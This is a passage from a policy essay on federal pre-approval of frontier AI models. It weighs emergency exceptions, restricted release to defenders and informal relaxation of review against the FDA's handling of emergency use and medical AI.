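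Waiting to see what happens would reveal little about a rare disaster. If the two reviewers from the hypothetical meant the chance of disaster in the first year, the optimist gave a quiet year a 99 percent chance and the pessimist gave it 90 percent. After a quiet year, someone who had thought them equally likely to be right would still give the pessimist about a 48 percent chance of being right. That year would settle far less than RECOVERY did, and the AI release could stay in force for years because nothing had visibly gone wrong, even if the pessimist had been right all along.

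### Emergencies that justify release, and emergencies that justify a ban

An exception can still be reasonable. In the hypothetical, hospitals are shutting down while the regulator holds a tool that might help them. A law with no exception would force officials to withhold the tool, or tempt them to break the law. Out of Control notes that FDA procedures slowed COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, when speed mattered most. It opposes pre-approval altogether but describes giving cyber defenders early access to powerful tools as reasonable.

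Early access for defenders would also change the calculation. Suppose that releasing the model only to hospitals, utilities and software companies keeps three quarters of the expected benefit and reduces the chance of disaster to a tenth:

| Release | Expected benefit | Net result if the optimist is right | Net result if the pessimist is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| To everyone | $600 million | Gain of $500 million | Loss of $400 million |
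| To selected defenders | $450 million | Gain of $440 million | Gain of $350 million |

With these invented numbers, the restricted release is worthwhile on either estimate, so officials could act without settling the argument about risk. A law without an exception would forbid even the restricted release. The advantage disappears if the restriction fails, and Brett Giroir's attempt to send stockpiled hydroxychloroquine to pharmacies shows how soon officials may try to get around a restriction. A developer can check who logs in to its servers more easily than a government can track tablets, but political pressure to widen access would be the same.

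Emergency powers can also keep a model off the market, and under current law this is their more likely use. Mark and Scher suggest that existing emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control foreign transactions during a declared emergency, among the laws officials might use. According to a Lawfare analysis, however, courts would probably reject a review system based on that act, and the Defense Production Act, which Joe Biden used to require AI testing in 2023, is unlikely to be a stable basis either.

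The Fable 5 restriction relied on export controls instead, and Londoño warns that the White House could use such tools against any company that declines its supposedly voluntary tests. Political pressure could therefore lead to two abuses, the early release of a favored company's model and the suppression of a rival's.

A company could challenge a ban in court more easily than the public could challenge a release. A developer that cannot sell its model has an obvious injury, and perhaps a constitutional argument. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment may protect some parts of AI development, though they expect an approval law with fair procedures to survive. A member of the public who feared an emergency release would have to show a personal injury before anything had gone wrong. The physicians' group that sued over hydroxychloroquine failed to show such an injury.

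### Relaxation without an emergency

Officials could relax the federal review of frontier models without declaring an emergency or changing a rule, because the review has no published standard. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites an Axios report from July 2026 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Nobody outside the process could tell whether the model had met a standard or officials had lowered one. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), which opposes mandatory review, also warns that informal arrangements leave companies unsure how much influence the government has over their releases.

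A regulator with a formal standard can still choose to apply it to fewer products. On 6 January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions. Morgan (2026) warned in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that many generative AI tools could now reach clinics without the agency's sign-off, which they would probably have needed before. The FDA had changed which tools it would examine, so it did not need a declaration from the health secretary or a finding that any particular tool "may be effective", as it would for an emergency use authorization.

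The FDA may go further. In an August discussion paper, it asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about the benefits and risks of generative AI devices before they go on sale and rely more on monitoring them afterward, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). There is a scientific case for this, since these devices can behave differently after release and no test beforehand could cover every conversation with a patient. But AI Now Institute found that the FDA has significantly less power over a product once it is on the market. The change would also last longer than an emergency authorization, which depends on a declaration that a later secretary can end.
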